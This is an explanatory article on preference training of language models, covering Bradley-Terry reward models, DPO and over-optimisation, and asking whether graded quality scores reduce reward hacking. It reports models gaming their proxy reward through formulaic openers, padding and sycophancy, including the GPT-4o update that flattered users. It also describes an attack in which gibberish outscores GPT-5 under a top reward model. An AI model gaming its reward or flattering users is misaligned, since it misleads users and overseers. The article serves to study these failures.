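# Do continuous quality scores reduce reward hacking in preference-trained language models?

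## What are preference training, quality scores and over-optimisation?

Preference training is a stage in building a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers collect judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, then adjust the model to produce more responses like the better ones. This stage follows the long initial training on text and usually a shorter round in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Developers use preference training because nobody can write a formula for a helpful explanation or a good story. Lambert's introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference data as a substitute for such a formula.

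Training raises the measured quality of responses, but this measure is only a stand-in for real quality. Past a certain point, real quality can stall or fall while the measure keeps rising. One proposed remedy is for the judge to score how good each response is, or how much better one is than the other, instead of noting only which response won. Some researchers report better models from such scores, while others find that continuous rewards are easier to game.

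For mathematics and programming, developers now rely mostly on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs tests on the code. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) that preferences remain valuable where no such check exists. Their two test cases are clinical counselling and creative writing.

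### Three ways to record a judgment

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation, fit for a ten-year-old, of why the sky is blue. Response A answers in four plain sentences. Response B is just as accurate but leans on the term "Rayleigh scattering" and never explains it. A judge, who may be a person or another language model (an LLM judge), reads both and prefers A. The judge can record this in three ways:

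- **A win.** A beats B. This is a win/loss label, or binary label, and it holds no information about how strongly the judge preferred A.
- **A strength on a scale.** A is "better" than B, where the judge could also have chosen "slightly better" or "much better".
- **A score for each response.** A gets 4 out of 5 and B gets 2. Subtraction gives the score gap, or margin, which is 2.

Preference strengths and quality scores are both graded labels because they show how far apart two responses are in quality. Scores also show how good each response is. For example, a pair rated 5 and 3 has the same gap as a pair rated 3 and 1, but the weaker response in the first pair is as good as the stronger response in the second.

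*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both preference strengths and quality scores for the same pairs of responses. Annotators rated each response from one to five on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then compared the two responses on a six-point scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, or marked neither as valid. The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between strength of preference and difference in helpfulness. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A direct comparison can reveal differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

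### The Bradley-Terry model

People who compare the same two responses often disagree, so a theory of preference labels has to deal in probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a real-valued quality score, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the score gap:

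$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses, *r* is the score, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

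Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Comparisons can therefore determine the gaps between the scores of responses to one prompt, but not their absolute level. The formula also sets the unit. One Bradley-Terry point is the gap that produces a 73% preference, which may be more or less than one point on a judge's five-point scale.

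### Training with a reward model

The older of the two main training routes has two stages. Developers first build a reward model, a network that gives each response a number. They take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs a single value, and fit it to the preference data. For each pair, with *y_w* the winner and *y_l* the loser, they minimise the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

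This penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded result. The penalty is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the winner leads by 1, and 1.31 when the loser leads by 1.

In the second stage, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Baldo and colleagues, for instance, sample 16 responses to each prompt and compare each score with the group's average. The further a response scores above the average, the more the update raises its probability, so the size of the scores matters as well as their ranking.

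Developers do not let the model pursue the score without limit. They maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

In this objective, π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The KL divergence *D*_KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, taken over responses the trained model writes, and it is zero when the two models assign every response the same probability. Rafailov and colleagues say that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves variety in the responses.

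The coefficient β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the reference model, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to its starting point. For any fixed reward *r*, the objective has an exact solution in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by *e*^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B and β = 0.5, the ideal model's odds of producing A rather than B are *e*², or about 7, times the reference model's. With β = 0.1 the factor is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a modest lead in score can outweigh a large difference in the reference probabilities.

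### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is *Z*(*x*), the rescaling factor, which would require a sum over every possible response. It depends only on the prompt, however, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score gaps, so it cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

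$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made a response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The language model therefore serves as its own reward model, and developers need only a fixed set of labelled pairs and do not have to sample new responses during training.

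Beta (β) has the same meaning as before. To give the winner an implicit lead of 1, training must multiply the odds of winner over loser by about 7 if β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a factor of 22,000 spread over a winning response of 200 tokens raises each token's probability by only about 5%. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts.

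### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

On either route, training raises a proxy for true quality, which is either the reward model's score or the implicit reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference between the proxy and true quality to compression, since truthfulness, tone, safety and much else have to fit into one number.

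True quality is hard to observe, so experimenters usually replace it with a checkable task or a stronger "gold" judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and compared the proxy and gold scores as optimisation went on. They present over-optimisation as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

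Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy score without the intended quality. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model on reward-model scores alone, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In their creative-writing run, almost every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" is harmless, but the habit spreads during training because it raises the score. Common forms of reward hacking include padding, since longer answers tend to get higher ratings, and sycophancy, which is agreement with the user regardless of the facts. Sycophancy reached users of OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that, after an update, the model endorsed nearly anything a user wrote. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics, but the company withdrew the update within three days.

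Over-optimisation is the part of training in which a higher proxy score goes with lower true quality. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it in much the same way. The same counselling run is an example. Baldo and colleagues used MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations, to estimate true quality. The model's MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while its reward-model score kept rising. In creative writing, the corresponding fall was from 58.9 to 54.8.

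Researchers detect reward hacking and over-optimisation in different ways, although many writers use the terms interchangeably. They find reward hacking by reading responses and naming the trick. They detect over-optimisation when the training score and a separate measure of quality diverge, even if nobody can yet name the behaviour responsible. Reward hacking can also occur without over-optimisation, since a model may learn a trick early on while its responses are still improving overall.

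### What "continuous" describes

The phrase "continuous scores" can refer to the labels that judges give or to the reward that training raises, and one can be continuous when the other is not. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which developers collect judgments as wins, losses and ties, or as strengths on a scale, and then reduce them to a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. This step discards any information about how strongly a judge preferred one response. An ordinary reward model trained on these win/loss labels still gives every response a continuous score, in the form of a real number, and so does the implicit reward in DPO.

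Developers can also make the reward coarser and leave the labels alone. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, contrast the continuous output of reward models with verifiable rewards, which are typically pass or fail. They object that many reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and they sort the scores into a few levels before training on them. Labels and rewards thus combine in four ways:

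| | Continuous reward | Reward with a few levels |
|---|---|---|
| **Win/loss labels** | Ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model; standard DPO | Ordinary reward model, with its scores sorted into levels as Viswanathan and colleagues propose |
| **Graded labels** | Reward model that learns to predict ratings; versions of DPO that use score gaps | Reward model that learns to predict ratings, with its scores sorted into levels |

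Replacing win/loss labels with graded ones changes the information about quality that enters training, while sorting rewards into levels changes the signal used to train the language model. It could therefore be true both that richer labels help and that finely graded rewards do harm.

### The argument for graded scores

The case for graded scores as a remedy is a case about labels. The reward is continuous before the change and continuous after it. The argument runs in four steps:

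1. Preference-trained language models over-optimise the proxy. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues reports the pattern both for training with a reward model and for DPO.
2. Win/loss labels contribute to this. A narrow win and an overwhelming one produce the same label. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add that a labelled pair may contain two good responses, two poor ones, or one of each. Promoting one response and suppressing the other suits only the mixed pair, and the label gives no clue which pair is which.
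3. Graded scores supply the missing information. A score gap shows how decisive the win was, and a score for each response also shows whether the loser was any good.
4. Training on graded scores therefore reduces over-optimisation.

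## How much do preference-trained models over-optimise?

The first step of the argument, that preference-trained models over-optimise their proxy, has the most evidence, but there is no single figure for how much they do so. In most experiments, quality rises and then falls. When the fall begins and how steep it is depend on the training method, model size, the amount of preference data and how far training takes the model from its starting point.

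### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model because tracing a curve of true quality takes a great many judgments, and human judgments are expensive. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count gives a network's size) and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions.
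2. The gold model scored both responses in each of 100,000 pairs, and the response with the higher score always won.
3. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these win/loss labels and kept the rest for checking. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

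The experiments used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* responses from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and only the average over many questions follows a smooth curve. The pothole's score also shows that the gold model can be wrong. The experiment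 measures only the proxy's error relative to its labeller, and any difference between the labeller's scores and what people want would add to that error.

### The shape of the curve

For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and *d* is how far training has moved the model from that start, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β are fitted to the data. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves early on, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. This β is different from the β that sets the KL penalty.

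The gain peaks where the slope, α − β log *d* − β, is zero, which is at log *d* = α/β − 1. It is back to nothing at log *d* = α/β. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak lies at *d* = *e*^1.5, about 4.5, and the whole gain is lost at *d* = *e*^2.5, about 12.2:

| Distance *d* | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
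| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

For a response of 200 tokens, a KL divergence of 20 is a small change per token, with training raising each token's probability by about 10% on average. The table also shows that the curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping at *d* = 2 gives four fifths of the best possible gain with a fifth of the KL divergence.

Larger proxies did better. As proxy size increased, α hardly changed but β fell steadily, and small changes in β have large effects. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the best gain from 1.8 to 3.1. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

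Best-of-*n* sampling follows a different curve, *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*), and covers far less distance for the same gain. Its KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 10 for *n* = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the curve after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000, which is stronger support than a good fit to existing data. Because the methods differ, a KL divergence that is safe for one may be far too high or too low for the other.

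A stronger KL penalty made the model stop drifting from its starting point sooner but did not change its gold score at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings. When they used a larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, its gold score improved less than the smaller model's but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

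That last result does not seem to hold everywhere. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, with an objective that drops the reference model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at a KL divergence that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models. Well-tuned training with a KL penalty, by contrast, remained stable. A developer therefore cannot safely choose when to stop training one model from the KL divergence at which another model's quality peaked.

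### Why the score falls instead of levelling off

Errors in a proxy can do two kinds of damage, the first of which is to slow improvement. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for luck. If noise accounts for half of the variation in proxy scores, each extra point of proxy score brings on average only half a point of gold score. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but under this simple model it never starts to fall.

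The fall must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any it was trained on. This is their interpretation, which they did not test separately. It matters for graded scores because a graded label gives more precise information about the responses in the dataset but none about responses outside it.

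### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using three objectives. DPO always rewards a larger lead in implicit reward for the preferred summary. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) stops rewarding a larger lead once it reaches a set margin, and IPO (identity preference optimisation) pulls the lead towards a fixed value and penalises overshooting. The researchers trained each objective and size at seven KL budgets, set by the strength of the KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with summaries by people.

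Under all three objectives, the win rate (the share of comparisons that the model's summary won) rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. With wide budgets, models usually did best after seeing a quarter of the data, then got worse over the rest of the single pass. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters.

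A win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip in one run is weak evidence of over-optimisation. The stronger evidence is that the pattern recurred across objectives and model sizes, and again with a different model, Gemma 2, on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data. The curve from the reward-model experiments fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted them about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape.

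Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether padding alone explained the decline by adding a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the relation between KL budget and win rate, but over-optimisation remained and may even have become worse, so length is not the only thing these models exploit. At small KL budgets, the corrected model also won less often than the ordinary one.

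The usual training statistics give developers little warning of over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit reward picked the winner of a pair was almost unrelated to the win rate. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) also warn against using the loss on held-out pairs to decide when to stop training, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. A model can get better at telling good responses from bad ones in a fixed dataset while its own responses get worse, because the DPO loss compares only the two responses in each pair and does not constrain the probabilities of any others.

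The newest comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning from a reward model has a mixed result. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, trained models on Anthropic's dialogue data with both methods. Under DPO, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving while the win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, reward and win rate rose together for as long as the researchers tracked them. When KL divergence was small, though, DPO had the higher win rate at the same divergence.

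This is a real but limited exception to the usual pattern. A run can end before its performance peaks, and the counselling model that Baldo and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning did get worse. Over-optimisation is common on both routes, but it ranges from severe to undetectable.

Some of that variation comes from methods that keep win/loss labels. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) presents a version of DPO that kept the model closer to the reference model and showed no over-optimisation, even with a weak KL penalty. Barla and colleagues trained several DPO models on separate parts of the data and favoured responses on which the models agreed. Their method did better than DPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Even if win/loss labels contribute to over-optimisation, developers can reduce it without replacing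 them.

### What more data can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied one. In their theory, the best achievable gain in gold score is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL budget, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of gold scores among responses, and *p* is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

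The formula comes from a selection problem. The best of *n* random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log *n*) above the average. A KL budget of *K* allows a choice among roughly *e*^K responses, while *M* comparisons carry information about at most 2*M* responses, of which only a fraction *p* suit the prompt. The smaller of these two counts limits *n*. Once *K* exceeds log(*pM*), the comparisons provide no more information about quality, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

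To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and used the proxy to choose among them. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for the square root of *M*, and 57.1% for *M* itself. The data therefore rule out fast growth with *M*, but the top two candidates fit almost equally well for this proxy. For the larger proxies, the square root of log *M* is more clearly the better fit.

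Either way, the returns from more data diminish sharply. Increasing the number of comparisons, *M*, 500-fold from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) only from 2.5 to 3.6. Ten times as much data justifies adding only about 2.3 to the KL budget.

The new law still predicts the rise and fall and explains where the turning point should lie, but it is not yet a guide to training. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, and did not train a language model against the proxy. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence for the same gain, so their KL budgets do not carry over directly. Their gold judge was also again a reward model, not a group of people.

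### The labels in these experiments

None of these experiments compares win/loss labels with graded ones. Gao and colleagues had a gold score for every response and could have trained proxies on those scores, but they used only which response won. They briefly tried picking each winner at random, with the higher-scoring response more likely to win, and found the results noisier. They used preference probabilities only after the experiments, to put the scores of different proxies on a common scale.

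Aouad and colleagues used win/loss labels throughout and varied only their reliability. In one set of runs, the response with the higher gold score always won. In another, they drew the winner from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. With these noisier labels, the best gold score still grew in about the same way with more data, though the fit was looser.

Their theory's upper limit on the achievable gain would hold even if every label were an exact quality score, because the proof counts how many responses appear in the dataset and doesn't use the form of the labels. Well-chosen win/loss comparisons already come within a factor of about 1.4 of that limit when the dataset is large, so in this model graded scores could add at most about 40% to the gain. The model is a severe simplification, because in it knowing the quality of one response doesn't help predict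 the quality of another. Real reward models learn features that many responses share, so graded labels could help them more or less than this.

### Tests of current reward models

Scaling experiments show the average effect of increasing optimisation, while other tests look directly for mistakes that a language model could exploit. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one with a deliberate flaw. For 784 of the pairs, two lawyers prepared questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping the length and structure. Law students reviewed the results. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

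The researchers tested eight open reward models on 967 of the pairs and counted how often each gave the good response the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Good response scored higher | Worst of 13 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 | 70.0% | 45.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 | 74.2% | 21.4% |
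| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 | 82.8% | 65.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 | 71.0% | 43.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 | 84.1% | 60.9% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 | 79.9% | 61.4% |

The most serious weaknesses are not visible in the averages. GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the good response higher in only 21.4% of the pairs where the flaw was a missing caveat, so training a model against it would tend to reward overconfident answers. Larger InternLM2 models did better than smaller ones, but the 20-billion-parameter version still scored below a 3-billion-parameter model.

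A small set of labelled pairs is enough to correct some of these errors without retraining. An ordinary reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the features in its final layer. Liu and colleagues took pairs in which the model had scored the hacked response higher, found the direction in which the features of the hacked responses differed from those of the good ones, and removed it from the weights. In the categories they targeted, the share of correct preferences rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points.

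A benchmark of prepared flaws cannot show which reward-model errors a language model will learn to exploit in training. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for such errors in an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The researchers trained a language model to raise its score from the reward model, but passed its output through a fixed shuffle of the vocabulary before scoring, so the reward model received gibberish. The gibberish scored −18.15 on average before training and +43.78 after, compared with +17.48 for GPT-5's answers. All 800 test responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average lead of 26.3 points would mean odds of more than 200 billion to one in favour of the gibberish.

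Random strings of tokens scored only −3.42, so the target does not give high scores to all nonsense, and the search had to find particular patterns. Zhang and colleagues also made the search easier than ordinary training by shuffling the vocabulary and switching off the KL penalty. A normal language model gives such strings a tiny probability, so it would be unlikely to generate them. The attack shows how wrong a highly ranked proxy can be far from its training data, but it does not measure the proxy's error in normal use. Neither study tested whether training on graded labels would have made the reward models more robust.

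### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, an example of a proxy failing in a deployed product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

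The checks before release had the same weakness. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. The episode fits the pattern of a proxy improving while quality falls, although OpenAI's account includes no measurements of quality during training that could be plotted as a curve.

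OpenAI's account is also weak evidence about win/loss labels. A thumbs-up is binary, but it rates a single response rather than comparing two. The main fault OpenAI describes is in what users tend to approve of, so five-star ratings from the same users could have favoured agreement just as much.

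## Why can win/loss labels push a model too far?

The second step of the argument for graded scores is that win/loss labels contribute to over-optimisation. When a label records only which response won, the training loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, however small the real difference in quality.

### Hard and soft targets

Let *D* be the winner's lead in implicit reward, a different quantity from the distance *d* in the over-optimisation curves. The DPO loss for a pair is then −log σ(*D*), and its slope is

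$$\frac{d}{dD}\big[-\log \sigma(D)\big] = \sigma(D) - 1$$

Training widens the lead *D* when the slope of the loss is negative and narrows it when the slope is positive. A win/loss label is a hard target, meaning that it sets the desired preference probability σ(*D*) at exactly 1. Because σ(*D*) is below 1 for every finite *D*, the slope is always negative.

Now suppose the label records the probability *p* that a judge prefers the winner. The loss becomes −*p* log σ(*D*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*D*), with the slope

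$$\sigma(D) - p$$

This is zero at *D* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With a soft target, training therefore stops increasing the lead at that value and reduces it if it goes higher.

If two responses are nearly equal in quality, with a true score gap of 0.2, 55% of judges would prefer the better one under the Bradley-Terry model. The table compares the two targets for this pair. Its last column divides the lead, *D*, by β = 0.1 to give the change in the log probability ratio of winner to loser.

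| Lead *D* | Implied preference | Slope, hard target | Slope, soft target (55%) | Change in log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.50 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% | −0.45 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 73% | −0.27 | +0.18 | 10 |
| 3 | 95% | −0.05 | +0.40 | 30 |
| 5 | 99.3% | −0.007 | +0.44 | 50 |

For a pair that judges can barely tell apart, training with the soft target stops at *D* = 0.2, where the odds of winner over loser are *e*², or about 7, times the odds in the reference model. With the hard target, training is still increasing *D* when it reaches 5, where the factor is *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. If each response has 200 tokens, a factor that large means raising the probability of every token in the winner by about 13% and lowering the probability of every token in the loser by about 12%.

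A pair with a true gap of 3 would have the same label and the same hard-target slopes, so training widens the lead in both narrow and decisive wins. Raising β cannot restore the difference, because it rescales every lead by the same factor.

In practice, the shrinking slope limits the damage. If training could change *D* freely in small steps proportional to the slope, *D* would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching a lead of 10 would take about 145 times as many steps as reaching a lead of 5. A short run therefore ends with moderate leads even though the target is infinite.

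### Why the KL penalty does not stop it

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why the KL penalty in the objective DPO is derived from may not keep *D* within bounds. If every judge prefers one response, the Bradley-Terry model can match that certainty only with an infinite score gap. The ideal model multiplies each reference probability by *e*^(r/β), where *r* is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. An infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite, so the losing response gets zero probability however strong the penalty is.

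Win/loss labels can push a model too far even when preferences only look certain. In the paper's example, 80% of people would prefer one response, but the few judgments in the dataset happen to agree. Three judges would all agree 52% of the time for that pair, and 26% of the time for the 55% pair above. If the dataset has only one comparison per pair, it can't show any disagreement, so every preference looks like 100%.

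Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved a version of this for whole datasets. They assume that each response appears in only one pair, each pair is compared once, and training can adjust the probability of each response separately. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum only as every winner's lead goes to infinity, for any β. A larger β can slow the approach to that solution but doesn't change it.

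Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the prediction on a toy problem with three possible responses and one comparison for each pair. One response beat both others, and DPO moved nearly all the probability to it at every β they tried. The test shows what the loss produces if training continues long enough. They trained for 18,000 steps and reused the same three labels tens of thousands of times, which no developer would do with a language model.

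Ordinary reward models have the same loss and therefore the same slope, with the score gap in place of *D*. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage training is safer because developers regularise the reward model and its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage still works. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, which may be one reason why He and colleagues saw it peak and decline while reinforcement learning kept improving. Even finite scores can be too far apart, because doubling every score gap has the same effect on the ideal model as halving β.

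### Where the probability goes

An unlimited lead does more harm because it can grow even as the winner becomes less probable. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Suppose training makes the winner 10 times less probable and the loser a million times less probable. The ratio has improved by a factor of 100,000, so with β = 0.1 the lead is 1.15 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.27. Both responses have lost probability, so other responses must have gained it, and the loss for this pair doesn't depend on which ones.

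Fisch and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, a model minimises the DPO loss as long as every losing response's probability goes to zero and every winning response keeps some probability, however small. Such a model can put nearly all its probability on responses outside the dataset, which no judge has seen.

They also worked out which responses gain in a very simple model that picks each word independently, without regard to order. Suppose the winner is "the sky is very blue" and the loser is "the sky is very green". Training raises the probability of "blue", lowers that of "green", and does not favour the words the two sentences share. With enough training, the most probable five-word output is "blue blue blue blue blue", and the winning sentence becomes rare. Real language models take account of word order, so this example illustrates the mechanism but does not predict what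 they will do. It does suggest that pairs of very similar responses are the riskiest.

A model can improve even as the winning responses in its training data become less probable. In summarisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose at first as these probabilities fell, and dropped only after the probabilities had fallen past a certain point. They point out that developers usually train the reference model to imitate the winning responses, so almost any movement away from it makes those responses less probable. Since win rates rose at first, some of the lost probability evidently goes to better responses.

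The same experiments suggest what guides the model outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and better under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity to change extrapolates from the simplest feature that separates winners from losers.

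### When win/loss labels are enough

The hard-target argument has an important limit. If many judges compare the same two responses, a fraction *p* of the labels favour one response and the rest favour the other. The average slope is

$$p\,\big(\sigma(D) - 1\big) + (1 - p)\,\sigma(D) = \sigma(D) - p$$

which is exactly the slope for a soft target. Win/loss labels drawn repeatedly from the Bradley-Terry model therefore lead to the right gap. The strength of the preference is missing from each label but present in the collection.

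Measuring the gap for the 55% pair to within 0.1 (one standard error) takes about 400 judgments. Training does not need that many for every pair, because a network learns features that many responses share. If it cannot tell two similar pairs apart and their labels conflict, the conflict keeps the lead finite. The proof by Fisch and colleagues rules this out by assuming that training can adjust each response separately. They argue that this assumption is more realistic than it looks, since language models have billions of parameters and most datasets have one or a few comparisons per pair.

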